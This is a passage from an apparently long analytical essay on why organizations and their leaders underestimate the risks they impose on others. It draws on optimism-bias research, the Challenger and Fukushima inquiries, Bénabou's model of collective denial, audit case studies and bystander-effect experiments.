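All of these effects get stronger as the event gets rarer, and they apply equally to good and bad events. Unbiased people should therefore look pessimistic about rare good events, which helps distinguish a statistical illusion from real optimism. Harris and colleagues revised Weinstein's list to include more rare good events, such as marrying a millionaire, and gave it to 102 students. The students rated themselves less likely than average to experience either the bad events or the good ones. The perceived frequency of an event explained 58% of the variation in their answers, and its perceived desirability explained none.

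Weinstein, James Shepperd and two other psychologists replied to Harris and Hahn in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They pointed out that people can be optimistic compared with others or with an objective standard, and that researchers can look for either kind in a group or in an individual. Harris and Hahn's criticisms apply mainly to studies of whether a group is optimistic compared with others, and the four psychologists thought even those studies were only partly weakened. The criticisms don't affect the findings about overconfident entrepreneurs, for example.

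Harris and colleagues accepted the distinction but noted that most of the research is of the vulnerable kind. They ran four experiments in which everyone saw the same information, so no statistical illusion could arise. In one, students looked at a grid of hospital beds, some contaminated with a deadly virus, and estimated the chance that they, or a student called Sarah, would get a contaminated bed. In two others, people estimated the odds of losing £5 in a game, either for themselves or for another player. People did not rate a bad outcome as less likely for themselves than for somebody else in any of the four experiments.

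These tests are well controlled, but they also remove most of what might make a leader optimistic. Nobody can control which hospital bed they get, and a grid of black and white squares leaves little room for seeking out reassuring evidence. Harris and colleagues say they did not test whether people gather information in a biased way. Their results make it hard to believe that wanting a good outcome is enough alone to lower people's estimates of a bad one, but they are weaker evidence about a chief executive who chooses which tests to commission.

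The security surveys use the kind of comparison that Harris and Hahn criticized, so they can't settle whether executives are biased. The statistical explanation does fit the 2005 figures rather badly, though. It works for rare events and reverses for common ones, and the students rated the average person's risk above the middle of the scale. If that means they thought security problems were common, the illusion should have made them look pessimistic. (A 4.85 on a seven-point scale isn't a probability, so this is only suggestive.)

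### The inside view and the outside view

A leader can also underestimate a risk without comparing their organization with others. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways of forecasting. Someone taking the inside view starts from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the foreseeable obstacles, while someone taking the outside view ignores most of those details and asks how similar cases turned out.

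Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum, and everyone on it expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. He then asked a curriculum expert in the group how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years, and added that the present team was slightly below average. The expert had known this when making the same optimistic forecast as everyone else. The team took eight years to finish.

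The inside view tends to underestimate risk because a project can fail in many more ways than its planners will think of. Each of these is unlikely, but the chance that at least one happens may not be small. A safety team could make the same mistake if it lists the ways its product could cause a disaster, judges each to be improbable, and adds up the probabilities, because the total leaves out everything that isn't on the list. When the same people think about the whole industry, they have no such list and are more likely to rely on a general sense of how often technologies go wrong. The two estimates could differ simply because people made them in different ways.

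Evidence that the outside view improves forecasts comes mostly from project planning. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found in 1994 that students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55. In a further experiment, remembering past projects alone didn't improve students' forecasts, but the bias disappeared when the researchers made them connect those memories to the current forecast. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared forecasting methods on real projects and found that basing the forecast on the results of similar past projects worked best for cost and time. In a four-year tournament on geopolitical questions, less than an hour of training, which included advice to look for comparable cases, improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11%.

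Comparative optimism has proved harder to reduce. Weinstein and William Klein reported in 1995 that several attempts to reduce it, including telling people about relevant risk factors, had failed. The outside view also needs a record of similar cases. Curriculum teams and railways have one, but for a disaster that has never happened, someone has to decide which cases count as similar, and a leader who wants a low risk estimate can choose reassuring ones.

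### Right on average and too sure

Managers aren't always too optimistic about their own firms. Jose Maria Barrero's *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (2022) compares US managers' forecasts of their firms' sales growth with actual growth and finds that the forecasts were not too high on average. This makes it less likely that finance chiefs in the CFO Survey are being too optimistic when they rate their own companies' prospects above the economy's.

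Barrero found that managers were too sure of their forecasts, underestimating how much sales would vary. They also overreacted to recent events, forecasting too high after good news and too low after bad.

Managers who are too sure of a forecast can greatly underestimate the chance of a disaster, even if their central forecast is right. Suppose a firm will go bankrupt if its sales fall by 30%. Its manager correctly expects no change in sales, and the true standard deviation is 15 points. If sales follow a normal distribution, the chance of bankruptcy is about 2.3%. A manager who thinks the standard deviation is 10 points will put the chance at about 0.13%, roughly one-seventeenth of the true figure.

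But overconfidence makes risks look smaller for the organization than for society only if managers are more overconfident about their own firm than about everything else. Finance chiefs are overconfident about the stock market too. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey reported in 2013 that finance chiefs gave ranges for market returns that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time but did so only 36% of the time. If leaders are equally overconfident about everything, they will underestimate disasters for society too.

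Some research predicts a gap in the opposite direction. Moore and Healy report in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that people think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse than others at difficult ones. Leaders who regard a safety problem as extremely hard would then expect to handle it worse than their rivals. However, people are overly certain on both easy and hard tasks.

Managers get unusually good practice at forecasting sales, because they learn within months whether a forecast was right and have many past quarters to learn from. They get no such practice at judging the chance of a catastrophe, even if their sales forecasts are accurate.

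### The lowest of five honest estimates

The gap can appear even if no leader is biased, because the leaders who go ahead with a dangerous project tend to be the most optimistic about it. If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect makes the decision. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. In their example, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

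Suppose five firms are considering the same project, which has a 10% chance of causing a disaster whoever carries it out. Each firm estimates the risk honestly, and the estimates are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the five estimates will on average be about 5.3%, or 1.16 standard deviations below the true risk. The firm with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead.

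If firms go ahead whenever their own estimate is below 5%, the chance that someone does rises quickly with the number of firms:

| Number of firms | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one firm goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 43% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 67% |

If the five firms shared their estimates and acted on the average instead, the chance of going ahead would be about 0.25%.

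This explains why the firm running a project thinks it safer than other people do, but not why its leader would rate the risk as low for their own firm and high for the field. That gap appears if leaders misjudge their own safeguards, because the one who goes ahead will have an unusually low estimate for their own firm and an ordinary estimate for everybody else's. If leaders misjudge the technology as a whole, the one who goes ahead will give lower estimates than other people for both, and there will be no gap. Entrepreneurs may be selected in the same way, because people who thought their business would probably fail had less reason to start one.

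The lowest estimate may also be low partly because that firm is safer. Suppose that half of the variation between the five estimates reflects real differences in safety and the other half is error. The firm with the lowest estimate would then have a true risk of about 7.7% on average. It would be right to think itself safer than its rivals, but it would still underestimate its risk.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that each actor give more weight to the fact that others have declined to act. A firm that is the only one willing to go ahead should suspect that its estimate of the risk is too low. Conversely, a group can be too cautious when any member can block a project, because the most pessimistic member then decides.

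### From harm to oneself to harm to others

Almost all of these estimates are of harm to oneself or one's own firm. The study closest to the problem of risk that an organization poses to others is *Cloud Computing Providers' Unrealistic Optimism regarding IT Security Risks* (Loske, Widjaja and Buxmann, 2013), which looks at companies that store other people's data. It found that providers significantly underestimated their services' exposure to security risks, mainly because they overestimated their control, and that this made them less inclined to add security measures. A breach would harm both the provider and its customers, so the study doesn't isolate risk to others.

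Feeling in control should contribute to optimism bias at least as much when the danger comes from a company's own product as when it comes from attackers, because a company has more control over what it builds than over who attacks it. Its leaders also know their own precautions in far more detail than anyone else's. Having only a vague picture of other companies might contribute less. In a small industry where a few firms hire each other's staff, leaders have quite a clear picture of their rivals, and people compare themselves less favourably with someone they know.

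Wishful thinking could affect leaders whether or not they care about the public. Dricu, Jossen and Aue (2022) report in *Sociality of future outcomes moderates the effects of warmth and competence* that people are overoptimistic about the future of those they like and pessimistic about those they don't. *Cultural Differences in Vicarious Optimism* (2025) describes a similar bias in how people revise their beliefs about others they care about. A leader's concern for the public might therefore lead them to underestimate the danger to it. An indifferent leader wouldn't have that motive, but might still want to believe that their company does no harm. In 2017 Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay found that almost all of their 270 participants overrated their own morality, and that they overrated it more than their competence or sociability.

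The clearest difference between risks to a firm and risks it poses to others is feedback. A firm notices when it is robbed, but it may never learn that its product injured somebody, particularly if the injury takes years to appear or has several possible causes. Experience and feedback both reduce comparative optimism, and leaders get less of either when their firms harm others, so they have fewer chances to correct their estimates of that harm.

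Drivers endanger both themselves and others, and 80% of those in a 1981 study by Ola Svenson thought they were better than average. But skill is not the same as risk, and few drivers ever cause a death, so a driver's record is weak evidence of how dangerous they are. Factories that must report every chemical leak would provide a better test. A researcher could ask each plant manager to estimate the chance of a leak reaching the neighbours in the next year, both at their own plant and at a typical similar one, and then count the leaks that reach them.

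## How organizations arrive at low estimates of their own risk

An organization can greatly underestimate its own risk even if nobody in it has an optimism bias. The people who understand each part of the work pass their judgments to managers, who combine them, and somebody approves a figure before a deadline. Errors can enter at any of these steps.

Suppose a machine has ten parts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying it on any given run, and ten engineers look after one part each. The company asks them to report any risk above one in 500, so none of them reports anything. Their manager then tells the board that the machine has no significant risks, although the chance of losing it is about 1% per run. Every engineer judged their own part correctly, but the reporting threshold excluded the small risks before anyone could add them up.

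Deadlines and incentives also tend to lower risk estimates. A manager who reports a high risk has to explain it and may have to delay the project, while one who reports a low risk can usually carry on.

### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, about how NASA had estimated the danger. According to Feynman, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at roughly 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

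The launch range's safety officer had taken the outside view described in the last section, counting 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100 but not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk.

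NASA officials objected that the failure rates came from unmanned rockets. For a manned vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA could not have justified flying people on a vehicle that failed once in 50 flights, so the officials may have treated a requirement as an estimate.

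Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre responsible for them | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

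The engineers who built the engines thought them about thirty times safer than NASA's own engineers did, so these figures don't divide neatly into cautious engineers and confident managers. The person with the least at stake gave the highest estimate of risk. Feynman estimated the risk from unknown faults alone at 1 in 500 or higher. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, including three times in the second half of that period. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or about 500 missions for one engine.

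The managers' figures also fail a simple version of the coherence test. They put the risk at 1 in 100,000 for both the engines and the whole shuttle. Taken literally, this leaves no risk for the boosters, which caused the accident.

The shuttle's record before the accident couldn't settle the disagreement between the engineers, who put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100 per flight, and the managers, who put it at 1 in 100,000. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, which had a 79% chance of happening on the engineers' figure and almost 100% on the managers', so the record favoured the managers by a factor of less than 1.3. The accident favoured the engineers much more strongly, because the chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights was 22% on their figure and 0.025% on the managers'. When NASA retired the fleet in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about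 1 in 68.

### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on the records of the Challenger decision and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She argued that the people who worked on the boosters had gradually come to accept damage that the design ruled out, while following NASA's rules throughout. She called this the normalization of deviance, and she found the same sequence again and again in the years before the accident:

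1. Engineers find a sign that a part isn't behaving as its designers expected. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, although the design allowed for no erosion.
2. Officials formally acknowledge that the risk is higher than they had thought.
3. Engineers study the evidence. They concluded that gas would erode the ring only slightly before the joint sealed, and that a second ring was there as a backup.
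4. Officials formally accept the risk and report their reasons up the chain of command.
5. The shuttle flies and comes back. Erosion is now something that happens on successful flights.

The next time engineers found erosion, they compared it with the erosion they had already accepted, so only worse damage looked like a warning. When they found worse damage, the same process began again from a higher baseline. Each step was small, and few people took part in enough of them to notice how far the standard had moved. Senior managers mostly saw summaries of decisions that others had made.

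By the last flight, Feynman wrote, this reasoning had led officials to claim "a safety factor of three" for the rings. On a flight a year earlier, gas had eroded a ring a third of its radius deep, and a test had shown that a ring would hold until a cut was a full radius deep. Feynman compared the erosion to a beam in a new bridge cracking a third of the way through under its normal load. Engineers give a bridge a safety factor so that it can carry unexpected loads without cracking at all, so the crack would show that the design had failed. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out that the next case would be three times worse.

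The standard for the engines' turbine blades changed in a similar way. NASA's original rule required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the period it wanted to certify. It then applied the rule to individual components. When engineers found cracks in blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, which removed the factor of two. Officials called the limit conservative because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that is 1,900. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, officials argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, a definition under which no engine had failed.

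Feynman conceded that the last argument might be right, since inspectors might always catch a crack before the blade broke. Engineers do learn that some anomalies are harmless, and to outsiders this looks much like the normalization of deviance. The difference is whether the engineers have found the cause. If they haven't, a safe flight is evidence only about that flight, just as surviving one shot in Russian roulette doesn't make the next one safer.

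Feynman put more weight on the schedule than Vaughan did. When engineers couldn't keep up with the launch timetable, he wrote, officials altered the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that they could still certify flights in time. Vaughan agreed that the pressure was real but thought it had become so much a part of how everyone saw the work that nobody felt they were choosing between safety and the schedule. Their accounts suggest different remedies. Punishing managers might help if they knowingly trade safety for punctuality, but if the standard changes without anyone noticing, somebody has to keep a record of the original and compare each new decision with it.

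### A regulator that shared the estimate

NASA's low figure came from inside the organization, while in Japan the regulator went along with a low figure it should have corrected. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the utility TEPCO, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an inquiry, which held 900 hours of hearings and published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* in 2012. According to NEI Magazine's *A manmade accident*, the report found that the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator had amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator served the company it was supposed to control.

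The commission called the disaster "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In the passage reprinted in beSpacific's *Report*, it traced the root causes to organizational and regulatory systems "that supported faulty rationales for decisions and actions", rather than to any individual's competence.

Part of the problem was that, according to the commission, when the danger of a tsunami came up, TEPCO looked at the risk to its own operations, such as having to shut down reactors or having a weaker position in lawsuits, and ignored the risk to public health. A company that thinks this way has a reason to fear evidence about tsunamis more than tsunamis themselves, because the evidence could lead to a shutdown next year, whereas a large tsunami might not come for centuries.

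Like Feynman, the commission had the benefit of hindsight. Investigators rarely look as closely at plants that have had no accident, so nobody knows how many well-run companies have similar arguments in their files. The inquiries show how organizations can produce low estimates, but not how often they do.

### Why one person's denial makes another's more attractive

The explanations so far have mostly involved people following procedures, but people may also prefer not to know about a risk. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou models how that preference spreads through a group even though each member responds rationally to the others. The members work on a joint project and all receive the same news about whether the project is good or bad. After bad news, each can accept it and stop working, or deny it and carry on. Denial here means forgetting the news, explaining it away,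 or not thinking about it.

Work costs each member c. The project's value, θ, is θH if it is good and θL if it is bad, and each member eventually receives

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

where effort is 1 for someone who works and 0 for someone who stops. The larger 1 − α is, the more each member's fate depends on colleagues. People also feel hope or dread while they wait for the outcome, and s is the weight they give to those feelings. Denial therefore buys hope, at the price of wasted work and some extra damage.

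Whether denial spreads depends on whether work on a bad project still benefits colleagues (θL is positive) or harms them (θL is negative). If it still does some good, as when a bank's staff keep issuing ordinary mortgages in a mild recession, colleagues' denial makes the bad news less bad and easier to face. If it does harm, colleagues who carry on make the outcome worse for everyone, so the truth becomes more painful and denial more tempting. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle.

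Suppose a project has an 80% chance of being good. If everybody works on it, each member gains 10 when it is good and loses 10 when it is bad. Working reduces a member's payoff by 1, a fifth of the result depends on the member's own effort (α = 0.2), and feelings about the future count a quarter as much as the outcome itself (s = 0.25). Denial carries no penalty of its own, and people value later outcomes as much as earlier ones.

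When bad news arrives, a member whose colleagues are all realists can stop work as they do and get a payoff of 0. A member who denies the news keeps working. They lose 1 from the work and 2 from their own contribution to the damage, but gain 2.5 from hope, a quarter of the 10 they now expect. The total is −0.5, so denial leaves them worse off.

If all the others deny the news, a member who accepts it can't stop them. That member loses 8 from their work and another 2 from dreading that loss, for a total of −10. A member who joins in the denial loses 1 by doing the work and then the full 10, but gains hope worth 1.5, for a total of −9.5, which is slightly better. Hope is worth less than before because people who know that their group buries bad news can't be fully sure of the good news. They still put the chance that the project is good at 80%, which makes it worth 6 on average, and hope is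 worth a quarter of that.

| After bad news | Others accept it | Others deny it |
|---|---|---|
| A member accepts it | 0 | −10 |
| A member denies it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

Each member does best by doing what the others do, so the same people with the same news could settle into either realism or denial. In denial, they all end up 9.5 worse off.

Both cultures can sustain themselves only if colleagues' denial does enough damage. Writing q for the chance that the project is good, Bénabou's condition is

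(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The left-hand side reflects a member's temptation to deny the news whatever colleagues do, and the right-hand side is the loss that colleagues' denial inflicts on that member. In the example they are 4 and 8, so the condition holds. If only 30% of the result depended on colleagues, the right-hand side would be 3, and acceptance and denial would no longer both be possible outcomes for the group. The weight on feelings must also be moderate. In the example, everyone accepting the news is the only stable outcome below a weight of about 0.21, and everyone denies it above 0.30.

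In a hierarchy, denial spreads mostly downwards. A manager's delusion can lead to workers losing their jobs, but a worker's delusion does the manager little harm, so workers have more reason to adopt the manager's view than the manager has to adopt theirs. An engineer may come to sincerely believe a risk estimate that began with the chief executive.

In the model, a bad project harms the people working on it, so the model describes risks to an organization better than risks the organization imposes on others. If a factory's leak would poison strangers far downstream without harming the factory, its staff would have no loss to dread and no reason to deny the risk. They might acknowledge it calmly and carry on. Denial would spread among them only if they cared about the people downstream, or if the leak could also ruin the company.

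### Whether leaders believe their own figures

Feynman thought NASA's managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government funding, or might have sincerely believed their figure, which would imply "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. Public statements can't show which explanation is right, because managers would say the same thing in either case, so how people use their own money is better evidence.

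Before the 2008 financial crisis, Wall Street firms bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, a business called securitization. Many people later suspected that the staff knew house prices were about to collapse. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by using public records to trace mid-level managers' own property deals. They took the managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006.

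If these managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes before prices fell in 2007–2009. But selling and moving is expensive, and even someone who sees a bubble may not know when it will burst. So the three economists also looked for a weaker sign of foresight, whether the managers had avoided buying more property in 2004–2006. They compared the managers with stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and with lawyers who didn't practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms, so they probably also received the large bonuses that tempt people to buy houses.

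The managers did not sell before prices fell, and during the boom they bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones. Their property did significantly worse than that of the comparison groups. Once prices fell, they also had a higher rate of selling homes they had bought in 2004–2006, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last. The property of managers whose firms' shares did badly in the crisis did particularly badly.

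The result makes it unlikely that these managers knew a general crash was coming. It fits Bénabou's account of shared wishful thinking but doesn't prove it, since even someone who weighed all the evidence correctly might have missed the bubble, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They also couldn't see whether the managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housebuilders' shares. A manager could have known that the subprime loans in a security were bad while expecting house prices in their own neighbourhood to hold.

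The managers seem to have been too optimistic about the whole housing market, including where they lived, and not only about their own firm. The study shows that people who work closely with a dangerous product can sincerely underestimate the danger. But someone who calls the field's risk grave and their own firm's risk small already recognizes the danger in the field as a whole, which these managers seem to have missed.

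Employees have made similar bets on their employers. Bénabou cites figures showing that Enron's staff held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's shares before it collapsed, though they could have moved the money at nearly any point. At Bear Stearns, an investment bank that failed in 2008, employees held 30% of the stock until the last day. Some employees presumably kept their shares out of habit or loyalty, which would make the holdings weaker evidence of what they believed.

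### Those who run a system and those who check it

If an organization's estimate depends on who produces it, people with different jobs should see the same risk differently. *IT managers’ vs. IT auditors’ perceptions of risks* (2018) describes a quasi-experiment with 76 employees of a financial institution, some who managed its computer systems and others who audited them. The study drew on the actor–observer asymmetry, a proposal from psychology that people explain their own conduct by their circumstances and other people's by their character. For example, a manager might blame a late project on a difficult supplier, while an auditor would blame the manager. The two groups differed as the researchers expected from this theory.

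This is evidence that a person's role affects how they perceive risk, even among colleagues in one institution, but not that the auditors were right. Auditors may overrate risks because finding problems is their job, just as managers may underrate them. People also choose these jobs, so the difference might have existed before they took them.

*Perception deception* (Taylor, Brice and Robinson, 2016), a case study of a bank with branches in and around one large city, compared leaders' views of information security with the facts. The researchers interviewed 24 employees, from tellers to executives, and looked around the offices after hours. The chief executive rated the bank's security at eight out of ten, but admitted that this was "more intuitive" than based on data. Other executives also felt confident, mainly because the bank had never had a breach.

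The researchers then had someone phone 60 employees, including managers and executives, pretending to be from the IT department and asking for their passwords. Ten calls went to voicemail, and all 50 people who answered gave their password. The researchers also found customers' credit card details lying unattended and cleaners emptying the shredding bins into the ordinary rubbish. IT staff left modems on with passwords they had never changed, so former employees could still have logged in. After hearing this, the chief executive lowered his rating to about three "on the people side".

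Outside auditors and federal examiners had reviewed the bank every year and reassured its executives. But Taylor and colleagues found that the reviewers had worked from a checklist that the bank's own chief information officer filled in, and nobody had verified his answers. The reviews had therefore repeated the bank's view of itself with the reviewers' authority behind it. This is a single bank whose leaders were willing to let researchers in, but it shows how an estimate can gain credibility at each stage without anybody checking it.

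In a 2025 survey of senior executives about AI, the accounting and consulting firm EY found that chief executives worried more than the other executives did. At NASA, by contrast, management gave the lowest risk estimates. Chief executives may worry more because they mostly oversee the AI systems and answer for whatever goes wrong, whereas many of the other executives run them. EY sells advice on managing AI risks, so it benefits from a finding that chief executives are worried and their teams are not worried enough. The survey measured only worry, so unlike the phone calls at the bank, it can't show whose view was accurate.

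### Independent review and protected dissent

NASA provides the best evidence that independent review can help. Under political pressure, the agency had let its standards for the shuttle's boosters and engines decline, but Feynman found no sign of this in the flight software, which was developed under the same pressure. After the programmers had checked their own work, a separate group tested it as a sceptical customer would. NASA judged flight safety only by how the programs did in those tests. Staff treated any error found at that stage as very serious and traced its origin, and they had found only about six in the programme's history.

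Independence may not be the whole explanation. Engineers can easily test software to failure on the ground, where errors are unambiguous. The booster engineers had to interpret partial damage after each flight, which left much more room for argument. An outside reviewer might have had the same trouble, though one who kept to the original rule that O-rings should not erode would have objected by the second flight.

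Reviewers also need their own access to the evidence and some independence from the people they review. The bank's auditors were outsiders but relied on an insider's answers, and Japan's nuclear regulator had the legal power to intervene but had grown too close to the industry. Anyone who reviews an AI developer's safety assessment has the same problem as the auditors if the developer chooses what they see.

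Managers may not act on even a well-informed warning. Sarens and Nuijten studied computing projects that managers continued after internal auditors had warned that they were no longer viable. Some managers didn't hear the warning, some ignored it, and some overruled it. In experiments that Nuijten and colleagues published in 2016, managers were less likely to dismiss a warning when they saw the auditor as a partner instead of an opponent. This makes it harder to judge how independent auditors should be, because a partnership that becomes too friendly could come to resemble the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator.

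Protecting dissenters is meant to bring out warnings that people are afraid to give, and Bénabou's model suggests a reason to set up that protection early. Suppose the members of the group in the earlier example cared much more about their feelings, giving them twice the weight of the outcome. After bad news, collective denial would leave each of them with 1, because they would gain 12 from hope and lose 11. Facing the truth would leave them with 0, so everyone would want to silence a colleague who insisted on it. But a group that buries bad news also can't fully enjoy good news. Averaged over both kinds of news, each member would get 17 in a culture of denial and 23.2 in a realistic one. Members would therefore vote for protecting dissenters if asked before the news arrived, but against it if asked after bad news.

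This result comes from a model, and Bénabou noted that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm. The Challenger case also shows a limit to what protecting people who speak up can do. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the weather was too cold for the O-rings and recommended a delay. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The meeting had been called to hear the engineers, but they had no power to stop the launch.

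The software testers came closer to having that power, since a program that failed their tests was not fit to fly. But shortly before Feynman wrote, managers had suggested cutting back the tests as an unnecessary expense so late in the shuttle's history. He opposed this because a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

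## Diffusion of responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each actor's sense of duty to act as more actors share that duty. Optimism bias and poor reporting make a risk look smaller than it is, but diffusion of responsibility need not change the estimate. A leader can believe, without contradiction, that a danger is grave and that dealing with it is somebody else's job.

Suppose five factories discharge the same chemical into a river. All five managers accept that there is a 10% chance of a mass poisoning within a decade, and that each factory creates a fifth of the danger. But each manager thinks that the regulator should set a limit, or that the largest factory should clean up first. None of them has underestimated the risk, so a better risk assessment wouldn't change what they do, though it might change what a manager with an optimism bias does.

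An executive who calls a risk unimportant for the company in a survey may think the harm is unlikely, or may think that others ought to prevent it. A pollster could separate these two beliefs by asking how likely the harm is and then whose job it is to prevent it. The second belief can also lead to the first, because people who feel no duty to prevent a harm have little reason to find out how likely it is.

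### Bystanders to an emergency

In 1964 the New York Times reported that 38 people had witnessed the murder of a young woman, Kitty Genovese, from their apartments and that none had phoned the police. Commentators blamed apathy and city life. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the problem. Each witness could see figures in other windows, so they shared the duty to help and any blame for not helping, and each could suppose that somebody else had already called.

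Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested this on students in New York. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed personal problems over an intercom with other students, whose voices were recordings. One recorded student mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, begging for help until the line went dead after about two minutes. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and tell someone.

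| Bystanders, including the student | Share who reported the seizure before the line went dead | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one bystander would have reported it by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column combines the individual chances in the same way as the earlier formula for the risks from several firms. Each person in a larger group was much less likely to act, but there were more people who could, so the chance that at least one would act was almost the same. However, the victim would have waited longer in a large group. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had acted, and none of those who thought four others were listening had.

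Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and sweating palms and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still hesitating when the experiment ended. Scores for traits such as Machiavellianism and social responsibility didn't predict who would help quickly. Students in the larger groups also said that the presence of others had made no difference, although the figures show that it did. A leader's sincere assurance that the company would behave the same way if it were the only one in its field is therefore weak evidence that it would.

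The groups were small, with 13 students in the first and last rows of the table and 26 in the middle one, but later research has supported the main result. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous and when the bystanders were not strangers to each other. In an earlier experiment led by Peter Fischer, described in the British Psychological Society's magazine, *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants went to help if they were alone, but only 6% did if someone else was with them. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%.

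In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) examined street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander stepped in, for example by pulling an aggressor away or consoling the victim. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by about 1.1. Philpot and colleagues also note that later research has questioned the newspaper's account of the Genovese murder.

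The cameras recorded that most victims got help, but this doesn't refute Darley and Latané, because the footage doesn't show whether each person would have been more likely to help alone. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so roughly three-quarters did not intervene.

### When everyone has to hold back

Both studies concern a problem that one person can solve. If one student reports a seizure, help comes, so extra bystanders make up for each one's reluctance. Other dangers can be avoided only if everyone shows restraint, so each additional actor adds to the risk. If any one factory could poison the river, it is safe only if all five managers install filters.

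Suppose each of the five managers has an 85% chance of installing filters, the same as a lone student's chance of reporting the seizure. The chance that all five install them is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. If the presence of the others reduces each manager's chance to 31%, as it did in the largest group of students, the chance that all five install them falls to 0.3%. This reluctance barely affected the victim's chance of getting help, but it would make it almost certain that at least one factory kept polluting.

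A company whose product might harm the public also differs more basically from a bystander, because it would be causing the harm, whereas the students hadn't caused the seizure. Most people think the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. Bystander research therefore fits best where companies could fix a problem that none of them caused, such as a weakness in a shared technical standard.

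### People whose job it is to act

None of the people in these studies had an assigned duty to help, and Philpot and colleagues left out conflicts where police or paramedics were present from the start. A professional with a clear duty is more like the student who thought nobody else was listening, since the pressure to act falls on one person. Two lifeguards who share a beach can each assume the other is watching the swimmers, but a lifeguard working alone can't.

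Darley and Latané tested whether an expert's presence makes others less likely to act. In one version, the student believed that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five students in this version reported the seizure, and they were no slower than the rest. But the sample was small, and reporting a seizure takes no medical skill. A manager who has to judge whether a chemical is safe has a better reason to leave the decision to an expert, and may not check that the expert has made it. The bank in the last section had that problem because its executives relied on reviewers who relied on the bank's own information officer.

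The bystander effect is weaker in dangerous situations and among people who know each other, as the heads of firms in a small industry usually do. This gives some reason for optimism about professionals. But Fischer and colleagues attribute the weaker effect in dangerous situations to people recognizing them faster and more clearly as emergencies, which does not apply to a disaster that may happen in ten years.

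### The problem of many hands

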